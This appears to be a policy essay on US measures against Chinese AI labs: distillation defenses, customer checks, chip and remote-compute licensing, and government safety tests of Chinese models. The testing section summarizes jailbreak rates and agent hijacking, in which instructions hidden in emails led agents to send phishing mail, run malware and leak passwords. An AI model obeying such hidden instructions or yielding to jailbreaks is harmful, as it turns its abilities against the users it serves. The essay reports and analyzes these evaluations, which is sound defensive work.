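OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. They can close accounts used to break these terms, but they would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing that used a false name. Anthropic says some labs buy transcripts from resellers who save other people's conversations, and those labs may never have accepted its terms.

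Just Security recommends a complaint to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that depend on stolen intellectual property. An American company would have to present evidence and the accused lab could answer it, which would be much better than anonymous briefings. But Just Security overstates the Commission's power. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, that the Commission controls only physical articles. Under that ruling, it could block a robot with K3 installed but not a download of K3.

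The company would also have to identify what the lab stole. American copyright law requires a human author, so it generally doesn't protect a model's answers. An answer that a provider sells to any paying customer is hard to describe as a trade secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to protect it, and Anthropic encrypts Claude's hidden reasoning.

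Adding a lab to the Entity List requires much less proof but doesn't stop the lab from opening accounts. The agencies themselves say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, more than a year after it was listed.

A bill on distillation could ban training on a competitor's outputs, but that would also apply to American startups and university groups that do this on a small scale. A ban on using false identities to collect those outputs would be narrower, but existing fraud laws already cover much of that conduct. Under either version, American prosecutors could rarely bring the people responsible to court, so the practical penalty would probably be sanctions.

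Technical defenses are therefore the main remedy in use. The changes Anthropic described on October 12 mostly protect Claude's reasoning. On several recent models, newer accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation and still have Claude draw on its previous reasoning. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule covers every account that uses the API. A filter also looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Xu reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

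Anthropic estimates that these measures cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The estimate doesn't cover finished answers, and it can't include campaigns that Anthropic hasn't noticed. OpenAI described a similar combination of model training, filters and account closures in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Cooperation among providers matters because a lab that one provider shuts out can turn to another with weaker defenses.

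### The Chinese defense

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called it a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters' sources. American law may not treat most model outputs as intellectual property, so that offer would require little of Beijing.

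China's Ministry of Commerce responded more harshly after the September advisory. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry's spokesperson called the accusations groundless, said that American companies distill models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese labs. The three American agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that leading labs routinely distill their own models. The disagreement is about distilling someone else's model without permission and through fake accounts. Beijing was itself discussing tougher penalties for the theft of Chinese AI technology that summer.

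Beijing may have its own reason to stop part of the practice if Chinese labs have been sending Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their users' conversations into Claude, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive information from multinational companies and state-affiliated actors.

### What stopping distillation would achieve

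An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's new defenses offer a rough test of whether distillation is the main cause. If it is, Chinese models should fall further behind as their developers get less reasoning from American models to train on. Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source blamed partly on such defenses, fits this prediction. But by Raschka's measure, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro trailed the closed leaders in early December by almost exactly as much as K3 had at its release. It is too early to draw a conclusion, because Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro partly on data it collected before the defenses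 took effect. New American limits on rented computing will also make any later slowdown harder to interpret.

Stopping distillation would probably delay Chinese frontier models by months at most, and it would do even less to limit narrow military uses. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese defense research papers and patents that describe training small, specialized models on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). A project that needs only a few thousand answers would be hard for a provider to spot among its ordinary customers.

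The current defenses seem to place only a modest burden on most customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, so a company that sends a million could have up to a thousand wrongly blocked. Since September 24, it has to pay for those too. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some developers have had to rebuild software that shortens old conversations or changes tools mid-conversation. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

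Researchers lose more, because they can no longer study how the best models reason. Google once showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models, and prominent early research on reasoning relied on it. Google then hid the reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

The three agencies also want providers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil a copier's training data, but a wrongly suspected hospital or laboratory would receive worse answers without knowing it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a similar objection to Fable's hidden limits on helping people develop frontier models, since no clear line separates that work from much of AI safety research. By contrast, when Fable's safeguards detect distillation, Anthropic switches the user to an Opus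 model and discloses the change, so an honest customer can complain or take the work elsewhere.

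## Access on conditions: approved partners, customer checks and chip licenses

Conditional access makes permission to use a model or chip depend on the user, the purpose, or the safeguards in place. A simple form is to switch suspected distillers to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable.

Whoever sets the conditions has to decide who may use the system, for what purpose and with which functions, as well as who supervises the user and what ends the user's access. For example, a power company could be allowed to use a model with strong hacking skills to find flaws in its own software, but with the model's ability to write attack code switched off. The provider could log the company's requests and end its access if the company started probing someone else's network.

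Officials can therefore tighten the one condition that addresses a particular danger and leave other uses alone. But the same flexibility lets them favor one company over another or set terms that nobody can meet.

### Early release to approved partners

President Trump signed an executive order on new AI models on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, according to Tom's Hardware, whereas a draft that Trump declined to sign in May asked for 90.

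The order applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, allows a developer to ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

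The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. A covered model could go first to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

This sequence is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners might overlook these organizations.

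OpenAI tried a staged release before the agencies had written any procedures. On June 26 it released its new GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, to about 20 organizations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed the names and the government gave feedback. According to TechSpot (2026), the request for a staggered release followed concerns from two White House offices, and officials believed that a slower release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

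OpenAI agreed but objected to making the process routine, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including security teams. Twenty partners can cover only a tiny fraction of the organizations that have to defend themselves.

The restriction also covered more than the most dangerous model. OpenAI held back Terra, a cheaper model it described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. There may have been a reason, because OpenAI reported that all three new models improved on a hacking test when they had more time to reason. But officials published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether they considered Terra dangerous or didn't distinguish between the models.

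There is little public evidence that the head start made anyone safer. Showing that it did would require counting the flaws that partners fixed before the general release and estimating how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited. Staged release has a clear advantage over the shutdown of Fable and Mythos, since at least some defenders keep access while officials investigate. It is also easier to supervise 20 known organizations than millions of anonymous users.

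A place on the partner list is also commercially valuable. If one security company gets Sol and its competitor doesn't, the first can sell better services while the preview lasts. Large companies with Washington offices are more likely to get on the list than startups are. An official could also keep a company off the list because of a political quarrel without having to say so.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government's approach was "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, described an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules". The executive order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but OpenAI received the government's request while Anthropic's models were still offline, so it had good reason to cooperate.

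Developers have few ways to object. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses and that developers have limited ability to challenge a finding that their model is covered. The tests are classified, and officials share results only "as appropriate".

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to look harmless. But it could still publish the kinds of ability it tests for and the kinds of organization that can become partners. It could also set a date after which the developer may release the model unless officials give a written reason for waiting. If that reason is classified, officials could show it to a few of the developer's employees with security clearances. Someone who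 had no part in the original decision could hear an appeal.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House has no plans to publish it, according to Axios. Developers can submit closed models for review under security terms agreed with the government. A person familiar with the discussions said the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That may well persuade American companies with federal contracts to take part, but keeping the framework secret makes the favoritism problem worse, because a company can't compare its treatment with rules it hasn't seen.

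The framework states that it doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, but it doesn't settle what officials might ask of an American developer before the developer posts a model's weights.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". American closed models might wait for review while Chinese developers publish whenever they like. The 30 days alone probably wouldn't matter much, because by Raschka's measure the best Chinese open model trails the closed leaders by about three months, and the Americans would still be about two months ahead. A long partner stage would do more harm, which is another reason to limit it.

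### Checking customers

An approved list works for 20 organizations, but a public service needs another way to screen its customers. Banks already do this under "know your customer" rules, and several proposals would extend the idea to AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends verifying who can use frontier systems through the cloud, and limiting both computing and what people may ask a model to do. It argues that all three measures together would be harder for an adversary to get around.

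A provider can check a customer's country, identity or ownership. Country is the easiest to check because every request comes from an internet address, but a proxy can disguise where the customer is. To check identity, the provider can ask for a passport or company registration, which stops people from using invented names but not from paying a real person to open an account.

Ownership matters because a Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary in another country. American chip rules have covered such purchases since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that a business in Singapore needs a license for advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. This test covers an ordinary subsidiary but can miss an independent Singaporean company whose main customers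 are Chinese. Anthropic's rule for its models is based on majority ownership instead, so one test can restrict a company that the other allows.

Even an accurate check can block more lawful users than barred ones. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and must refuse 1,000 of them. If its check catches 95 percent of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag 950 barred accounts and 9,990 lawful ones.

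| | Barred accounts | Lawful accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 |

Only about 9 percent of the blocked accounts belong to barred users, because lawful users outnumber barred ones by 999 to 1 and so a small error rate among them means many lawful accounts are wrongly blocked.

The 50 accounts that get through may also be enough for a determined organization. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has described used roughly 3,500 accounts. The same check would have missed about 175 of them, which at the campaign's peak rate could still have sent almost 150,000 requests a day, about as many as Anthropic counted in DeepSeek's entire campaign.

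The results improve if the provider checks only the riskiest uses. Suppose 20,000 of the accounts want a function that helps with advanced hacking, and 500 of those belong to barred users. The same check would catch 475 of them and wrongly flag 195 lawful users, so most of the blocked accounts would belong to barred users. The other 500 barred users could still use the model for ordinary work, which may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI is developing a similar approach with business customers, in which access depends on the risk of a particular customer, user or task.

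These numbers are only an illustration. Providers have published how many accounts they closed, but judging a check also requires knowing how many barred users it missed, which is much harder to measure. American models are popular among researchers in China, where the providers refuse to serve anyone, which suggests that simple country checks miss a lot of people.

Customer checks become a hidden ban when the fine for serving one barred customer could far exceed the subscriptions lost by turning away many lawful ones. Banks in a similar position have closed the accounts of charities and small businesses with ties to risky countries because investigating each one wasn't worth the money. An AI provider could likewise refuse to serve Chinese citizens living in Canada, or every company in Malaysia.

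A right of appeal would help and need not be expensive. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 10,940 blocked accounts in the example would take about 2,700 hours, or a little more than a year of one person's work. The provider could tell blocked users which check they failed, let them supply documents, and promise an answer within a fixed time. A law could also protect providers that carry out a published set of checks in good faith, which would give them less reason to refuse whole groups of people.

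### Making hosts responsible for Chinese models

Conditions can also apply to the company that offers a model. A proposed executive order that the Trump administration shelved in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches, according to Axios. It was never tried, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

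The plan has a reasonable basis. A cloud company that offers Kimi K3 to thousands of customers can test it better than most of those customers can. If the company had to pay for failures, it would have a reason to test carefully and watch for unusual behavior.

The guarantee is difficult because a host can test a model on many prompts, but no set of tests can prove that the model will never write insecure code or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. After a breach, it may also be hard to show whether the model caused it. The customer might have given the model too much access to its systems, or an attacker might have used a stolen password.

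A cautious lawyer would probably advise against promising something nobody can verify, and many hosts would drop Chinese models. The order would then work much like a ban, although the government could deny having imposed one. The largest cloud companies might be able to bear the risk, but smaller hosts would have to leave the market.

Customers who lost a hosted service could still download the weights and run them on their own machines. Some would be less careful than the cloud company, and nobody else would be watching for misuse. For a small company without security staff, the rule could make a breach more likely.

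The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a more practical version. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, recommends that the Commerce Department establish best practices for cloud companies that deploy and monitor models from untrusted developers, despite describing Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to American security. This is more practical because a host can carry out a list of tests even though it can't honestly guarantee that a model is safe.

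The government could combine the two ideas by making a host liable only if it failed to follow the published practices. A host that ran the required tests, told its customers about the results and fixed known problems would not have to pay for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. Insurers could also price that risk more easily.

The rule's effects would depend largely on which developers Commerce called untrusted. If it listed every Chinese company automatically, hosts would have to test a harmless Chinese translation model but could skip a riskier model from another country. Commerce could publish its reasons for each listing and let a host or developer request removal by submitting new evidence. It could also require the same basic tests for all open-weight models, which would make the rule harder to use as trade protection.

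### Nvidia's H200 in China

The licenses for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip that is no longer the company's best, show how detailed such conditions can become. Until January 2026, BIS started from the presumption that it would refuse a license to sell the chip to China. It now decides applications for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the main conditions:

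- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the seller's American sales of the same chip, measured in total processing power.
- The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Military, intelligence and weapons users may not buy the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers. The seller must give BIS a list of planned remote users with ties to China, Russia or any of six other places.
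- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The cap on sales is looser than it sounds because BIS counts American sales since the chip first reached customers. A popular chip that has been on the market for years therefore has a high cap. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China.

The laboratory tests are the easiest condition to verify, but they only show that a chip is no more powerful than the seller claims. To learn who uses the chip after it reaches a Chinese data center, BIS mostly depends on statements from the buyer, and American inspectors can't visit without Chinese cooperation.

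A less noticed condition covers companies that rent out the chips. The exporter must confirm that these companies and their customers won't give anyone the license doesn't name the weights of models trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a lab like Moonshot from training its next model on rented H200s and then publishing the weights. The rule doesn't mention open-weight models, so it isn't clear that BIS intended this.

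The government also charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for the laboratory test, so the government can tax them as imports.

Few orders followed. BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them and didn't know whether Beijing would allow the chips in. A license doesn't guarantee a sale, because the buyer's government may have its own reasons to prefer domestic chips.

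The policy is hard to judge because neither its harms nor its benefits can be large while so few chips reach China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales are difficult to police and give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. Supporters can reply that licensed sales earn money for an American company and keep Chinese customers tied to its products.

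The H200 rule's conditions are public, which is a big advantage over the OpenAI partner list. If BIS intends to refuse a seller, the seller can respond before the decision becomes final and can appeal within the Commerce Department afterward. But a seller that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review, so BIS can still refuse. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", which suspends the easier review for all exporters that use the laboratory until they find another.

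Tariff revenue and diplomacy could influence these decisions, since the first gives the government a reason to approve sales and the second a reason to avoid enforcement. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November, Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS could reduce suspicion by publishing how many applications it approves and refuses, how long decisions take and the main reasons for refusal, without naming customers.

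### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. In its older advice, BIS said export controls didn't cover such rentals or the remote use of software. The interim rule BIS issued on November 16, 2026 narrows that position but doesn't completely reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

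The rule controls the chips and what data centers do with them, so it has a firmer legal basis than the order that Fable users faced in June. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that already has the chips needs a license if it starts serving such customers on that scale.

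BIS measures the amount in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The threshold is 12,000,000 units, according to Morrison Foerster. The most powerful chip that qualifies for the H200 policy has just under 21,000, so the threshold equals about 570 of them. A small company that rents a few dozen chips to run a chatbot stays far below the threshold, while a lab training a frontier model needs many times that amount.

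Operators could try to avoid the threshold by spreading customers over several sites, so the rule counts data centers as one if they are networked to share work. But a Chinese company could still rent 3,000 chips by taking 500 from each of six unconnected data centers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could use the chips to serve a finished model to customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires thorough checks on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. This spares a lot of ordinary business, but the same chips can also train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customers are running as well as who owns them.

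The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian data center company would have to wait for a license, while an American competitor there could buy the same chips without one. American ownership may reduce the risk of smuggling, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a large commercial advantage. An exemption for any operator that passed a published security audit would serve the same purpose with less favoritism.

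The rule only took effect on November 19, so it's too early to tell whether it works. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between releases if it loses its overseas computing, which suggests that rented chips matter. The rule will be hard to enforce because customer records can be false and operators lose business if they check customers too closely. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

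Existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain licenses for the large Chinese customers they already serve. If BIS has not decided by then, they may have to drop those customers even though it never refused them a license. BIS could prevent this by letting operators who applied on time keep serving those customers until it decides. The public can request this change in comments until January 19.

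Operators may also be reluctant to apply, because the rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deals. An operator that relied on the old advice could worry that its application would be used against it. Operators may also not know which officials to persuade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce will decide the applications.

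Congress could give these controls a clearer legal basis through the Remote Access Security Act. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after the House passed it in 2024, and industry groups and foreign governments have resisted the current one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Wise (2026), a trade lawyer at Crowell, expects the bill to require more customer checks and records of individual transactions. Congress could also use the bill to set a deadline for decisions and create a right of appeal, whether the limits themselves are strict or loose.

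## Safety testing as a condition of entry

A government can also let developers from any country offer a model once it has passed a safety test. No American law requires such a test yet, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has been assessing Chinese models since early 2025. Its results give some idea of what an entry test could establish.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

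CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to Just Security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

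The differences in security were larger. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. When CAISI used a common one, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

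In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test but no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. The model solved 40 percent of the Cybench hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. An American buyer who tested the model only in English would therefore have missed most of the censorship.

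By the spring of 2026, how far Chinese models lagged behind US ones was contentious, and CAISI (2026) tried to measure the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten.

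V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The method therefore gives GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. CAISI found larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of these, which used private questions, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. A regulator that relied on developers' own figures would have got a much more favorable picture of V4 Pro.

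Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked. An automated search for new attacks did break it, but took longer than it did with other open-weight models and less time than with American closed ones.

The results on refusals were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI's biology test measures willingness and detail, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone. Chinese models may be accurate enough to be useful, though. Remler's *Red Lines* report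 notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 percent.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had never before published a separate assessment of a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. One is ExploitBench, which is based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns points for each stage of an attack, up to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

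The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so comparing step numbers understates how far behind K3 was. K3 did complete the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

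These results have several limits. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the agencies could run, and K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was built with a route for the attacker and had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The American models were tested with their outer filters off, which makes the comparison of skill fair but doesn't show which product would help an ordinary customer more with an attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

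The agencies published their findings on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced K3 and four days before it released the weights. So governments can do at least some testing before a developer releases a model's weights, if the developer sells hosted access first. But the results soon go out of date. In July, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. By September, an American developer judged Z.AI's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking.

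### Four plans for a testing regime

Mark MacCarthy proposes in Just Security that the United States let any model, Chinese or American, onto its market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Remler, also writing in Just Security, in August 2026, wants the government to test Chinese models, turn the results into standards, and then restrict models that fail.

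Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded testing body in July. Developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

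The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead have private auditors check large developers' plans for managing catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23 and the House sent to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

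| Plan | Models it covers | Who tests | What a Chinese open-weight model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy | Frontier models from any country | An agency or industry body, perhaps later an international one | A pass before it enters the American market |
| Remler | Any model, large or small | CAISI, with allied governments | To meet published standards; Commerce could restrict it if it fails |
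| Hassabis | Models above set scores on capability tests | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Nothing at first, later a pass |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier models, with audits for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | Private auditors with a CAISI license | A published risk report, but no pass |

Rules based on a developer's size would miss important Chinese labs. The draft FRONTIER Act would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a risk report. But it would require an independent assessor only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI reports that Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would be exempt from the assessor requirement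 however dangerous its next model was.

Hassabis's rule fits the danger better because it depends on what a model can do. Its drawback is that a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. A short screening test could handle this, with a full assessment only for models that score above a published threshold.

Modified copies are a harder problem, since anyone can retrain K3 slightly and post the new version. Testing every copy would overwhelm any agency. A regulator could let a copy inherit the original's test result unless someone had trained it further on hacking or biology. The copy's developer would have to declare any such training honestly.

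Standards from CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would be voluntary at first. Remler expects purchasing rules to make them binding later, as happened with a NIST guide on protecting sensitive information that defense contractors now have to follow. NIST says CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support testing when agencies buy AI. That agreement could give the standards their first real use.

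None of the four plans specifies a passing score. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to judgment. Remler's more concrete list of things to measure includes jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Including the last of these in an entry test would be a mistake. Buyers may want to know whether a model repeats propaganda, but a government that kept models out for their political answers would be doing what the Cyberspace Administration of China does, and American courts might well stop it.

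Remler estimates that regular testing by CAISI would cost $60 million a year. According to Roll Call, the Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years and have CAISI look for security flaws in foreign models, though its powers would end three years after the law passed. The draft's sponsors prefer private auditors for much of the work because they expect auditors to adapt faster than a federal regulator (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)).

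Speed matters because customers adopt new models within days. *Red Lines* recommends that Commerce publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. CAISI and its British partner took a week to complete a limited test of K3, and CAISI took 22 days to finish its fuller report on GLM-5.2. A 72-hour report could warn customers about an obvious weakness, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to admit a model.

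Companies that offer models to others would have to enforce the test results, whoever runs the tests. Remler would apply the standards mainly to cloud companies, coding platforms and sellers of business software. These companies currently do little testing of their own. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer.

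A download site such as Hugging Face could check a file's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, against a list of approved models. That would stop the site from accidentally offering an unapproved K3, but an entry test would be as hard to enforce on private copies as a ban would be.

MacCarthy would let the government withdraw a model if continued testing turned up a new danger. Cloud companies could stop offering it within hours, but people who had downloaded it would need a warning and advice on how to limit the damage.

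The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for suspending a model. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce secretary could suspend it for 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order. Each order would have to explain how the developer could get it lifted, which Commerce's June letter to Anthropic did not do.

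Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order would also apply to modified copies of the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. That would probably include a cloud company with a commercial agreement with Moonshot, but probably not a startup that had only downloaded K3.

### Would Kimi K3 pass?

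K3 could pass one safety standard and fail another, depending on what each measures. A capability standard measures how much damage a model could help someone do, while a refusal standard measures whether the model's safeguards stop it from helping.

| Model fails if it... | Kimi K3 | Leading American hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own code on any ExploitBench target | Passes, with 0 of 41 | Fail, with 20 of 41 on average |
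| Completes the simulated network attack even once | Fails, with 1 of 10 | Fail, with up to 7 of 10 |
| Helps to build attacks when asked | Fails | Depends on their filters |
| Can run its own code on a target and also agrees to help | Passes | Depends on their filters |

The capability rules in this table ignore filters, so they would shut out the best American models. A rule based only on refusals would reject K3, but it would also reject a weak model that answers harmful requests with useless advice. Combining the two makes more sense, because a model is most dangerous when it is capable and doesn't refuse harmful requests. The table's combined rule would admit K3 because its hacking ability was too low for the rule to exclude it.

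K3 could also pass the safety test by chance. If it completes the network attack in 10 percent of attempts, it would still fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. K3 solved 0 of 41 tasks on ExploitBench, but even if those tasks were a random sample of browser flaws, which they aren't, its true success rate could still be up to about 7 percent.

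A pass mark close to a model's score would also give unreliable results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent two weeks later in the report on K3. Under a 23 percent limit, it would have passed the first time and failed the second. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring repeated runs and sending borderline cases to a second laboratory.

A regulator could set the limit according to how much a new model adds to what anyone can already download. K3, for example, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, but not hugely so. This approach avoids blocking models for skills that attackers already have. But if each release is only a little more dangerous than the last, a series of reasonable approvals can end with a model that nobody would have approved at the start, so the regulator would also need a fixed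 upper limit.

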